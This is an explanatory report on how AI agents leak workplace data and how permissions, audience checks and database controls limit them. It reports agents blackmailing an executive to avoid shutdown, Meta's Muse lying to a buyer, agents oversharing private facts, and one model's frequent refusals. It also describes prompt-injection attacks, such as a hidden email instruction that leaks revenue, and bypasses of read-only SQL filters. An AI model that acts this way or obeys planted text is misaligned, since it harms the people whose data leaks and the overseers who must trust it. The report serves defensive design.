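Supabase warns about approval fatigue, in which tired reviewers click "yes" without reading. In most of Cyberhaven's runs, even an attentive reviewer would have had nothing useful to read, because the agent decided what to mention. Human approval works better if separate software triggers it whenever something is about to leave the company and shows the reviewer the outgoing text itself.

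Even then the reviewer would have to read carefully, because agents disclosed whole documents and also worked facts from confidential records into new text. A control that looks for particular files would miss those facts. For example, a sentence giving the board's sales forecast does not carry the label of the board paper it came from.

The 87% rate comes from one simulated company and one task, so it can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. The task asked for a thorough public report and placed relevant facts in confidential files, so completeness conflicted with confidentiality. The simulated user handed every decision back to the agent, which is close to the worst case, although many busy managers would do much the same. Cyberhaven sells data security software and has an interest in the result, but it did not include its own agent security product in the test. Automated assessments classified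 the runs, and people reviewed 29 of them. The reviewers found that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the automated classification in 26, so there is little sign that the automated assessments reported leaks that had not happened.

The finding about asking first is probably more useful to the retailer than the overall rate. The retailer's agent doesn't publish marketing reports, but every reply it sends goes to 40 people, and the agent alone decides whether to ask the support lead about any part of a reply before sending it.

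### Private facts used against staff

An agent can also use information to cause harm without disclosing it to a new reader. In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of the email at an invented company. Each model read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

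The model had permission to read every email it used. The executive already knew about the affair, so he learned nothing new about it from the threat. The threat was wrong because of its purpose, which no access rule in the email system covered.

Anthropic deliberately made the scenario extreme. It put the incriminating emails where the model would find them and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. Telling models not to use personal information in this way reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

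Anthropic has reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the same test, meaning it never did this. This is progress, and it makes the original percentages a poor guide to current Claude agents. The result is weaker evidence about situations that look different, because the scenario has become famous and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

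A more likely problem in an office involves no threat to the model. For example, a manager preparing to dismiss an employee might ask the agent to "pull together everything relevant" and get back two years of chat messages in which the employee mentioned therapy, a divorce and a job interview elsewhere. The manager could already open each of those messages, but nobody at the company had ever collected them for this purpose.

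### Judging a disclosure by its context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity accounts for these cases. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which somebody shared it, not that as few people as possible know it. Whether a disclosure is proper depends on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it moves, including the purpose and any promise or consent. Changing one of these can make a proper disclosure improper, even if the words stay the same.

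Whether an agent should disclose something can depend on what its user has agreed to. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Grantham-Philips (2026) describes how Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse gave the buyer Robb's address, but it had accepted the offer and arranged the pickup without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged the buyer from Robb's account, falsely saying that Robb was there. Marketplace sellers routinely give buyers their address for pickup, so sharing it would have been normal if Robb had agreed to the sale.

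Access controls can check who is asking and which file or table they want, but usually not why they want it or where the answer will go next. An agent with broad access therefore has to judge for itself, from context, whether each sentence it writes is appropriate to share.

The available tests suggest that many models disclose sensitive data they should withhold, even when nobody attacks them. CI-Work, a test by Fu and colleagues, measures whether agents hold back the sensitive material that surrounds the information a task needs. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 51% among frontier models and concludes that more capable models leak more. A plausible reason is that a model that is better at finding relevant details has more of them to include, and users tend to prefer a fuller answer.

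Crosley's *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default* describes another benchmark, *Capable but Careless*, which was published in June 2026 and tested 15 agents that operate a computer, in scenarios without an attacker. Eleven agents leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leakage rate was 67.9%. But among the agents that were good at completing their tasks, the rate ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so competence doesn't make leaking unavoidable. GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9% of the time, and a company would soon stop using an agent that refused so often.

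Both benchmarks depend on someone deciding in advance which disclosures are proper, and people in a real company often disagree about that. The retailer's support lead may think it obvious that the whole channel is allowed to see which customers complained, but the customers might disagree. Employees also misjudge this, so a fair test would compare the agent with staff who had the same documents and deadline. In practice, though, an employee has usually read far fewer messages than the agent before answering, and can remember how a colleague looked when mentioning an illness.

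The kettle question shows how an agent can disclose data improperly while trying to help. The agent found that a batch with loose lids had reached customers and that the colleague who normally checks deliveries was on sick leave, which may well explain how the batch got through. An agent that tries to give the most complete answer will therefore tell the 40 people in the support channel about the sick leave, and the support lead will find the answer helpful. But the manager mentioned the absence in the warehouse thread so that the team could rearrange its shifts, and repeating it in the support channel breaks the terms on which the manager shared it.

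A more careful answer would be that the batch had missed its usual check, which keeps the useful part and leaves out the reason. This does not fully protect the colleague if everyone knows only one person does the checks, just as a permitted total can reveal an individual's figure when the group is small.

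## Whose permissions should the agent have?

An agent can disclose only what it can read, so its permissions limit the damage any mistake or attack can do. The retailer could let the agent use the permissions of whoever asks, give it one account for everybody, or give it an identity of its own with different permissions in each channel. The choice matters most when an employee asks about something they could not look up themselves, or when the people reading the answer have less access than the person who asked.

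### Borrowing the requester's permissions

With delegated access, the agent can read whatever the person asking can read. Products usually set this up with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without learning the password. When the support lead connects the agent to the order system, the support lead approves the agent's permissions on a login page. The login service then issues a token, a piece of data that the agent's software sends with every request. The order system checks the token and applies the support lead's permissions. Orlando's company runs its bug-fixing agent this way, so no session can read more than the person who started it can.

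In the simplest version, the token identifies only the employee. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, describes what this does to the audit log. If planted text leads an agent to export a customer list at 2 a.m., the log shows a legitimate employee running a legitimate export, and no field records that software did it unattended. The employee would have a hard time proving otherwise. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with explicit delegation, in which the token contains two identities. For the kettle question, the main fields might be:

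```json
{
  "sub": "support-lead",
  "act": { "sub": "refunds-agent" },
  "scope": "refunds:read"
}
```

Here `sub` is the person who delegated the authority, `act` is the agent using it, and `scope` restricts the agent to part of what that person can do. The order system can apply the support lead's permissions and still log both names.

Delegated access works well when the person who asks the question also reads the answer. It is awkward for a report that the agent prepares every Monday at 6 a.m., when the support lead is asleep and the token may have expired. The software can renew the token itself, but then a program holds a person's access even when that person isn't using it.

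The problem is more serious when an agent serves a group. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation's paper. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel, logged in with the CFO's own credentials. A junior analyst asks for the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens the executive salary schedule, which the CFO may read, and reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel. Using the permissions of the person asking would have prevented this leak, but it would not have helped if the CFO had asked the same question there.

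### One account for everyone

With a service account, the agent doesn't need a separate token for each person. An administrator creates a login for the agent, lets it read certain tables, and stores its password or key where the agent's software can use it. The agent then uses the same login for every query, regardless of who asked the question. The database log might show that the agent's account read 3,000 refund rows on a Tuesday afternoon, but not which employee asked, unless the company's software records that separately.

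The agent's account also needs enough permissions to answer everyone's questions. If finance asks about profit margins and support asks about refunds, the account needs access to both, so anyone in support can use the agent to look up margins. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use permissions that they don't have themselves. The database allows the query because the agent's login permits it and the request doesn't identify the person who asked.

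People can get data they shouldn't see from the agent without meaning to. A new member of the support team might ask whether the kettles are still worth selling and get the supplier's confidential price in the answer. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by planting text for the agent to read, as in the Supabase demonstration, where the agent's login was exempt from the rules that would have stopped a human support worker.

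Delegated access stops a colleague from getting more than their own permissions allow. But an attacker can still plant text that makes the assistant leak data the victim can read. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an attack like this that gets past a human reviewer. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. It finds $7 million in her mailbox and suggests 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees an ordinary date and sends it. A filter that looks for confidential figures would probably miss it too. The assistant stayed within Alice's permissions, but nothing checked whether Bob was allowed to see the revenue.

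### Permissions for each channel in Claude Tag

Anthropic's Claude Tag gives the agent its own identity and sets its permissions by channel. An earlier version of Claude in Slack had each user link a personal account, so Anthropic has moved away from delegated access in channels. Claude Tag still uses delegated access in direct messages, where the agent works with the user's own connectors and credentials.

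To set up a channel, an administrator creates accounts for Claude in the systems it will use, such as a service account in the data warehouse. Anthropic keeps the credentials in a separate store. When Claude sends a query, a proxy between its sandbox and the outside world checks the request against the administrator's rules and attaches the credential. Because neither the model nor the sandbox holds the credential, instructions planted in the text Claude reads can't get it to reveal the credential, though they could still get it to run a query that uses it.

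Each private channel gets a separate identity, while all public channels in a workspace share one. The retailer could therefore connect the refunds table only to a private support channel. If it connected the table for the whole workspace, anyone in any public channel could ask about refunds. By default, everyone in the Slack workspace can use Claude in channels, even without a Claude account, but an administrator can restrict this.

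Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two main reasons for the agent to have its own identity. Agents increasingly schedule their own work and respond to events after the person who made the request has logged off. Several people may also steer the same task. When three engineers and a product manager debug something together, for example, no one person's permissions are right throughout. Anthropic also mentions practical benefits. An administrator can cut off the agent everywhere by revoking its identity, and each system's log records the agent's actions under its own name.

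A channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, as long as the channel's settings include that repository. Anthropic calls this unusual but considers it a necessary step for agents that work with whole teams.

The argument about scheduled work is convincing for jobs that run without a requester, but it doesn't explain why the agent should ignore the permissions of someone who is asking. Keycard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* proposes that the agent use a credential with the requester's permissions that expires within minutes when a person asks, and its own identity when nobody is involved. Keycard has a commercial interest in this, but the split is sensible. The argument about teams is harder to answer, because using the requester's permissions determines what the agent may read but not who may see the result.

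### How Anthropic limits its own agent

Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, describe how Anthropic's data team uses Claude Tag. Claude queries the company's data warehouse through a service account without per-user row-level security, so anyone in the channel can ask about whatever the account can read. Peng and Zhao think this is the right design because the company doesn't want to give every Slack user a warehouse login. They also warn that permissions are easy to get wrong and hard to undo, and recommend five measures:

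- Restrict the account to tables that the data team has checked and maintains. Anthropic's agent can't read raw event records or employees' personal work areas, and tells the user when a question needs data outside its limits.
- Label every column that contains personal data, and deny the account access to those columns. Claude flags likely candidates among new columns, a person confirms them, and the label then carries over to any table built from them.
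- Describe in the agent's instructions how it connects and logs in, so that it can explain a failed connection instead of silently querying the wrong project.
- Treat adding the agent to a channel as giving every member access to its data. At Anthropic, a member of the data team adds Claude to a channel, and the team keeps the list of channels.
- Label each query with the conversation it came from and, where Slack provides it, the person who asked.

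The table and column limits provide most of the protection, because the warehouse enforces them whatever the model does. The query labels don't block anything, but they help the company find out afterwards who asked, though only when Slack supplies the name. Anthropic's product page for Claude Tag goes further and says the question of who asked "always has an answer".

The retailer would find these measures harder to copy. Anthropic has specialists who build and check the tables its agent reads, while the retailer's agent reads the production database directly. A company with 200 employees may also have nobody to keep a list of channels. The retailer could still hide the customers table from the agent and put one named person in charge of adding the agent to channels.

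Anthropic's advice on how much access to grant is inconsistent. Peng and Zhao recommend settling permissions before writing any agent code, because widening access later is much easier than reducing it. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* reports that the teams that benefit most grant "generous access from the start" and reduce it afterwards, but it also advises starting with a basic profile in a few channels. Starting with narrow access is better for customer records, because 40 people would still know what they had read after the retailer reduced their access.

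Much of the outside criticism is about tying permissions to channels. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that people join channels for convenience or to stay informed, and that companies rarely map who can use each channel's agent. Access therefore spreads as people join. The Alliance calls the underlying problem "authorization laundering", in which an employee's request gains the channel's permissions by passing through the agent. This is closely related to the confused deputy problem.

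Security vendors have also found details that administrators could easily miss. Anthropic says a shared channel can never give access to someone's private documents, because Claude uses no personal credentials there. But according to Tenable, some connectors, including Google Drive, reuse the login of the administrator who connected them. An administrator who connects a personal work account could therefore open its files to the channel. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* recommends a dedicated account for each connection. It also warns that a channel's own credential replaces the workspace's, but its repository permissions are added to those it inherits. Giving a private channel a short list of repositories would therefore not limit it to that list.

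Anthropic has announced a check on the requester, so that Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and that person's own permissions allow it. The Cloud Security Alliance noted that Anthropic had not yet released this check. It would keep the new support worker from learning the supplier's price by asking the agent, but a finance manager who is allowed to see the price could still ask about it in front of 39 people who are not.

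### Checking the audience

A stricter rule takes everyone who will read the answer into account. Call the set of people who can see the reply A. For each source d that the agent uses, call the set of people who may read that source R(d). The reply is safe to post only if

A ⊆ ∩R(d)

Everyone in the audience must have permission to read every source the agent used. Bhatt and colleagues apply this rule before any text reaches the model. In Bob's email example, the revenue figure would have stayed out of the context unless Alice had explicitly agreed to share it. Checking the finished reply would be too late, because nobody can reliably tell from "7 May" which document influenced it. A source therefore has to count as used if the agent reads it for the task, even if the agent never quotes it.

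Suppose someone in the retailer's support channel asks whether the kettle refunds cost more than hiring a second person to check deliveries. To answer fully, the agent would need the refund totals and the salary table. All 40 members of the channel may see the refund totals, but only three of them may read the salary table. Only those three may read both sources, and all 40 would see the answer, so the rule keeps the salary table out of it. The agent can still post the cost of the refunds, and one of the three can ask for the rest in a private message.

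The designs give different results when someone asks for salary figures:

| Who asks, and where | Requester's permissions | Shared account that can read salaries | Channel identity without salary access | Audience rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three, in the channel | All 40 see the figures | All 40 see the figures | Refused | Refused |
| One of the other 37, in the channel | Refused | All 40 see the figures | Refused | Refused |
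| One of the three, in a private message | Answered | Answered | Answered, if private messages use the person's own access | Answered |

A channel identity gives the same results as the audience rule here because an administrator left the salary table out. Anthropic says administrators can limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may see, which applies the rule in advance. This is simpler than checking every question, but the limit becomes too broad if someone with less access joins the channel.

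Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the login company Okta, proposes making this check automatic. Before the agent retrieves anything, software works out which permissions all members share and issues a credential limited to those, so the agent never fetches the salary table. Kolhe acknowledges that this depends on accurate permission records. If a file is open to the whole company by mistake, the agent could still retrieve it for any group of employees.

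The retailer would first have to work out who belongs to A. If the support channel is public, any of the 200 employees can search it, so the audience is the whole company, not just the 40 members. People who join later can usually read old answers too.

Defining R(d) for a database is harder. Perhaps five developers at the retailer have a login to the production database. If R(d) included only those five, the rule would block even a count of returned kettles. Anthropic's objection to giving every Slack user a warehouse login is fair, but the retailer can decide who may see refund counts without giving them a login. Someone has to make that decision for each kind of data, and software can't reliably infer it from existing accounts.

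The rule also makes an agent less useful as its audience grows, because larger groups have fewer documents in common. Bhatt and colleagues see this trade-off in Microsoft's Copilot Tuning. It trains models on a company's documents and gives an employee access to a model only if that person may read everything it was trained on. A model for the whole company could therefore learn only from documents that everyone can open, which may leave out much of the material that would make it useful.

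Even a perfect permission check can be too strict or too loose. An average salary across 200 employees reveals little about any of them, but the rule blocks it because the agent has to read the salary table. The rule also checks only who may read each source, so it would let the agent repeat the remark about the colleague's sick leave if the warehouse channel is public.

### Asking before sharing

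Microsoft's Channel Agent for Teams, which is in public preview, uses a less strict version. It won't use a file that the requester can't open. If the requester has access but other members don't, or if the agent can't tell whether they do, it shows the requester the answer and asks whether to share it. This means the agent doesn't have to refuse every time some members lack access. In Kolhe's example, an agent with this check would not have used the salary schedule to answer the analyst. If the CFO had asked instead, the agent would have checked with the CFO before sharing the figures. The requester still has to notice what is sensitive, and Bob's email shows how that can fail.

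Microsoft doesn't apply the check to all material. Once the agent has a meeting summary, it can use the summary to help any channel member, including people who didn't attend and have no access to the transcript. The agent displays a file's sensitivity label above an answer, but the answer doesn't inherit the label's restrictions, so a reader can copy the answer elsewhere. Microsoft also warns that the agent may gather information across barriers a company has set up between groups of employees.

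The preview also has a narrow scope. The agent reads channel messages, the channel's own files, meetings and, on request, the web. It doesn't work in private channels or with external users. A comparable check for the retailer would have to cover database rows and search results from many channels, where Microsoft's file permissions don't help.

### How far the standards have got

The OAuth token exchange standard, which Darinor dates to January 2020, predates today's agents. An agent's software presents the user's token to the login service and requests a new one for the task. The service can narrow the permissions and issue a token that identifies both the user and the agent. Darinor believes that most agent systems still don't use the standard, which fits South's observation that systems often log an agent's actions as if the user had performed them.

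South considers existing OAuth methods adequate when one company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and the user is waiting for the answer. The retailer's kettle question fits this description except for its 40 readers. OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, and in October 2025 South found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a group whose members have different permissions. A token that identifies the support lead and the agent contains no information about the other 39 readers.

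Connectors can also prevent the database from applying the user's own permissions. The Model Context Protocol specifies how an agent gets permission to use a connector, but South notes that the protocol had not fully standardised how the connector then logs in to the system behind it. A connector could check the support lead's identity and still query the database through one shared account, which would bring back the confused deputy problem. When an agent passes work to other agents, each one should get narrower permissions than the last, but cancelling all those permissions quickly remains a largely unsolved problem.

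Industry groups want an agent's identity to include more than a name. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, with a fresh check before each critical operation. This would expose an altered agent, but it would not help when an unaltered agent follows instructions planted in the text it reads.

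In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still preparing practical guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, proposes testing existing standards, including OAuth, on agents inside companies and writing a guide with working examples. Its open questions include how to apply least privilege when nobody can predict what an agent will need, and how to decide whether users may see an answer that combines several sources, which is the retailer's problem with salaries and refunds.

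*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme note for a November talk, reported that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still described the project as planned. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the access systems that agents depend on as "still maturing" in its response to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which matter for agents because a stolen token gives the thief whatever access it carries. NIST also argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. A company that follows this advice will know which agent acted and for whom, but will still have to decide who may read the agent's answers.

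## How is least-privilege access to databases and messages built?

Once a company has decided who may learn what from its agent, its systems have to enforce the decision. The rule they follow is least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its current task needs. Database administrators combine several settings to achieve this, because each setting blocks only some kinds of access. Suppose the retailer's production database runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, and the agent answers questions about refunds.

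### A replica and a separate login

The retailer can first move the agent off the live database. PostgreSQL can run a second server, called a standby or replica, that continuously copies every change from the live one. According to the *Hot Standby* page of PostgreSQL's manual, every connection to such a server is strictly read-only, and a session can't change this. Using a separate server also makes an inefficient query from the agent much less likely to slow down the shop's checkout. The replica's data is slightly out of date, and it may cancel a long query that conflicts with incoming changes, but neither matters much for a question about October.

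If the live server fails and the replica takes over, the replica becomes writable, and sessions that were already open can start writing to it. Even while the replica is read-only, some extensions let its sessions write to another database.

A replica doesn't protect customers' privacy, because it contains the same names and addresses as the original, so it doesn't satisfy Supabase's advice to keep agents away from production data. PostgreSQL can copy only chosen columns to a second server, but *Column Lists* warns against relying on this for security, because a malicious receiving server could obtain data from other columns. The warning matters less if the retailer runs the receiving server and the agent can't change what that server receives. However, the server would be an ordinary writable database, so the retailer would lose the replica's strict read-only guarantee.

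On either server, the agent needs its own database role, which is a login with its own permissions. Amazon Web Services' security notice *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit on every query. The notice warns against using an administrator's login, which can skip row-level rules, read stored credentials and end other people's sessions. A replica copies its roles from the live server, so the agent's login will also exist on the live server, where the retailer has to block it separately.

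Giving an agent a restricted role may not limit its access if its user account keeps broader roles. Chalmers's *Scoping AI Access to a Data Warehouse Without Exposing Raw Sensitive Data* describes connecting a coding agent to Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse, through a personal login that could read sensitive data. The exposure was easy to overlook because the setup worked well. Choosing a restricted default role would not necessarily have fixed it. Since a change in 2024, if a Snowflake user's "secondary roles" setting is blank, all of that user's roles are active in every session. Chalmers recommends creating a user for the agent that holds only one restricted role.

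### Read-only mode

Some connectors try to enforce read-only access by checking the text of each query for forbidden commands. This is unreliable because SQL, the language of database queries, offers many ways to write the same thing, and the check has to cover all of them. In September 2026, AWS disclosed that its PostgreSQL connector had an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so text planted by an attacker could lead to changes in the data. Five days later, it disclosed a similar flaw in its MySQL connector, where comments inside a query could get a forbidden statement past the check. The second notice, *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), calls the connector's read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says the real limit is the database user's permissions.

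AWS fixed both flaws, but not everyone gets such fixes. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a way around the read-only restriction in Anthropic's example connector for PostgreSQL. Anthropic had already retired the connector, but people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

PostgreSQL has a read-only mode, which an administrator can make the default for a role. The database then blocks changes however the query is written. But postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* notes that this default isn't really a security setting, since anyone can turn it off for their own session. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a blog series on PostgreSQL's settings, calls it "a guardrail, not a sandbox". An agent that can send any SQL it likes can also turn the mode off.

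The role's permissions are a firmer limit than the read-only default. If the administrator grants the role only permission to read certain tables, an attempt to change those tables fails in both read-only and read-write mode. The read-only default still guards against oversights, such as a stored function that runs with its owner's permissions and writes to a table the agent can't access directly.

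### Columns, views and rows

PostgreSQL lets an administrator grant access to individual columns. If the agent's role can read only a product's number and name, a query for every column in the products table fails with an error, so the agent must name the columns it can read. On a customer table, the same restriction prevents a careless `SELECT *` from bringing whole customer records into the agent's context.

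Column permissions don't stop the agent from working out a hidden value from permitted ones. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, give the example of a database that hides salaries but shows hourly wages and hours worked. Column permissions also can't hide parts of free text, so the retailer must either give the agent the whole column of customers' return notes or withhold it.

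A view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table, gives finer control because the administrator can leave out some columns, alter others and hide some rows. By default, PostgreSQL checks the view owner's permissions on the underlying table, so the agent needs permission only for the view. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* shows a view of a phone list that leaves the number blank for private entries.

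Hiding rows with a view requires an option called `security_barrier`. Without it, PostgreSQL may run part of the user's query before the view has removed the hidden rows. The manual gives an example in which a user writes a function that prints whatever it receives, and the database passes every hidden phone number to it. Built-in functions can also leak data, because many include the value they failed on in their error messages. The option is off by default because it makes some queries much slower. Even with it on, a determined user may learn something about hidden rows from how long a query takes.

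A view can also replace an identifying value with a stand-in. An agent checking whether the same customers keep returning kettles needs to recognise repeat customers, but it doesn't need their email addresses. The view could instead show a hash of each address, which is a fixed string that a formula computes from it. Chalmers points out that anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches, and suggests that production systems use a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. If the agent's queries don't need a column, leaving it out is simpler and safer.

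Row-level security attaches a rule to a table, such as "this role may see only Irish orders". Once an administrator turns it on, a role with no matching rule sees no rows, so a forgotten rule hides data rather than leaking it. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the rules don't normally apply to the table's owner, and they never apply to administrators or to roles with a special exemption, like the login in the Supabase demonstration.

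A view can expose rows that a rule hides from the agent's role. An ordinary view uses its owner's permissions, and its owner is often also the table's owner, so the agent may see every row through the view. To prevent this, the administrator can put the row condition into the view or set the view to use the permissions of whoever runs the query.

Row-level rules also require the database to identify who made each request. If all employees share one agent login, the database can't give the Irish team different rows from the British team. The agent's software could pass the requester's name as a session setting, but an agent that can write any SQL could change that setting.

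For the retailer, the main settings might look like this:

```sql
-- A login for the agent, without administrator rights
CREATE ROLE refunds_agent LOGIN;
ALTER ROLE refunds_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE refunds_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';

-- A separate area for the views the agent may read
CREATE SCHEMA agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA agent TO refunds_agent;

-- Refunds since September, without customers or their notes
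CREATE VIEW agent.refunds WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT product_id, refunded_at, amount, reason_code
  FROM public.refunds
  WHERE refunded_at >= '2026-09-01';
GRANT SELECT ON agent.refunds TO refunds_agent;

-- Product names, but not the supplier's price
GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON public.products TO refunds_agent;
```

With these settings, the agent can still count October refunds by product and compare them with September's. The broader query, which joined refunds to the customers table and selected everything, fails because the role lacks permission to read that table. The agent can identify the kettle but not why customers returned it, because the view omits their notes.

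### Limits, short-lived credentials and logs

An agent with the right permissions can still read too much at once. Wove, which makes software for international trade, limits its agent to 1,000 rows per query, and its database lets no query run longer than 30 seconds (*How we let Claude debug our production FMS in minutes*). PostgreSQL has a setting for the time limit, but a session can change it, just like the read-only default. PostgreSQL has no setting for the number of rows a role may fetch, so the connector has to enforce that limit.

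A row limit favours queries that return totals. If the retailer had 3,000 refunds in October, an agent limited to 1,000 rows per query could count them by product in one short result but would need three queries to read them all. The agent must be told about the limit, though, or it may treat the first 1,000 rows as the whole month.

Wove's access tokens expire after 15 minutes. According to AWS's *Connecting to your DB instance using IAM authentication*, login tokens for its hosted databases have the same lifetime, and AWS refuses new connections with an expired token. Expiry limits the use of a stolen token, but at one query a second and 1,000 rows a query, a thief could still read 900,000 rows in 15 minutes, which may well be every customer the retailer has ever had. A limit on total rows per session would help more. Expiry also doesn't protect against planted instructions, because the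 agent that follows them has a valid token.

Wove logs every query with its table, columns, filters, duration and row count. With a log like this, the retailer can work out after an incident which records the agent read, and can notice if an agent that normally fetches 20 rows suddenly fetches 20,000. The filters may contain personal data, such as the email address of a customer the agent looked up, so the log needs its own access rules.

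### Replacing free SQL

Many of these gaps exist because the agent can write any SQL. Wove's agent instead sends a structured request that names a table, columns, conditions and a sort order. Wove's software checks every table and column name against the database's list and then writes the SQL. The format allows joins and simple conditions but no functions or nested queries, so the agent cannot switch off read-only mode. Wove says it has been tempted to allow raw SQL for special cases but has extended the format each time instead.

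The company also built fixed endpoints that each answer one kind of request, such as the latest validation result for a shipment. In an example from the post, a customer's customs entry had failed a check. Within 90 seconds, the agent fetched the result and the attached documents and found that the invoice and the packing list gave different product codes. Wove says this used to take two to three hours, including the wait for an engineer. This is the company's own account of its product work, not a controlled comparison, but it shows that an agent can combine a few simple requests into an investigation nobody had planned.

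Wove's design prevents damage much better than it protects confidentiality. The company acknowledges that the agent's token gives broad access to internal data with no per-customer limits, and considers this acceptable only for a small, trusted engineering team. Checking that a table exists doesn't establish that the agent should read it. If an endpoint returns any shipment by its number, an agent could retrieve every shipment by trying one number after another.

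Another option is a layer of predefined business measures, often called a semantic layer. The company defines each measure once, for example:

refund rate = refunded orders ÷ delivered orders

It also lists the ways an employee or agent may break the measure down, such as by product, month or warehouse. When the agent requests the refund rate by product for September and October, the software writes the SQL and returns a small table. The agent never sees a customer record and can't use a definition of refund rate that differs from the finance team's.

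Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If only one customer in a town bought a kettle, the town's refund rate for kettles reveals whether that customer returned it. The company can suppress results for groups below a minimum size, but an agent could still request the total for 20 customers, then for 19 of them, and subtract to get the remaining customer's figure.

The bigger drawback is that someone has to define the measures in advance, and measures show what happened but not why. For the kettle question, the retailer could have the agent use measures to find the product, then call an endpoint that returns up to 50 return notes for one product and month, without customer numbers. The notes might still contain names, complaints or planted instructions, but the agent would read at most 50 of them instead of the whole table.

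### Limiting the message archive

Messages have no columns to withhold, so an administrator has to limit access by where and when messages were posted and how the agent can search them. In any chat system that a company hosts itself, an agent that reads the underlying database bypasses channel permissions, so it should use the system's own interface or a filtered copy instead. In a forum thread titled *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install?*, a team member at Discourse, which makes discussion software, warned that an agent with read-only access to the server could read personal messages, hashed passwords and secret keys. Discourse's security policy doesn't allow language models to access production databases.

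An allow-list names the channels the agent may read and excludes all others. A block-list names the channels it may not read and allows all others, which is riskier because employees create new channels all the time. If a director opens a channel called "project-bluebird" to plan redundancies, an agent with a block-list can read it until someone remembers to add the channel to the list. If someone forgets to update an allow-list, the agent only misses a useful channel.

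For the support lead's agent, the list might contain the support, returns and product channels. It should leave out the channels where staff discuss personnel and legal matters. It should also leave out direct messages, because people write them for one or two readers. Chat systems usually let an administrator approve an app for public channels without approving it for direct messages. Excluding channels still misses some sensitive messages, because people don't keep to the topic. The manager's remark about the colleague's sick leave, for example, was in a warehouse thread. Someone can also forward a message from a private channel into one the agent reads.

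A date limit excludes a lot of old material with little downside. To explain October's refunds, the agent could search only messages from September to mid-November, so it would not see a quarrel from 2022. But if the refunds happened because the retailer switched to a cheaper supplier in March, the agent would miss the cause. A company may therefore want to let employees extend the dates for a particular question.

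The software should apply these limits before it searches. Suppose the ten passages closest in meaning to "kettle returns" include eight from a legal channel about a dispute with the supplier. If the software filters after searching, the agent gets only two passages, even if dozens of relevant ones in permitted channels ranked slightly lower. Filtering first gives the agent the ten best passages it is allowed to read. It also avoids revealing that passages were withheld. Lahjouji and Colaco note that search ranking scores can disclose whether a particular document is in the archive.

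Filtering at the last step, by telling the model to ignore confidential passages, is the weakest option because the text is already in the context and has reached the model's provider.

### Access by purpose

The controls so far depend on who is asking and what they want to read. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish three models of access control. Role-based access control gives permissions to a role, such as support worker. Attribute-based access control uses characteristics of the person and the data, such as the person's department and the document's sensitivity. Purpose-based access control also compares the reason for the request with the reason the company collected the data.

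The idea goes back to the proposal for Hippocratic databases, which IBM researchers published in 2002 and named after the doctors' oath. They wanted the database itself to enforce principles that otherwise exist only in privacy policies. The company would store permitted purposes and each person's consent alongside the data, and the database would check them at every access. If P(d) is the set of purposes for which the company may use data item d, a request for purpose p succeeds only if the requester has permission to read d and

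p ∈ P(d)

The retailer collected its customers' addresses to deliver orders and handle returns. A rule that limits data to the purposes it was collected for could let a courier query with the purpose "delivery" read an address, but withhold it from the support lead's question, which has the purpose "product quality". The same rule could stop a manager from using an agent to gather two years of remarks about an employee's private life, even though the manager is allowed to open each message.

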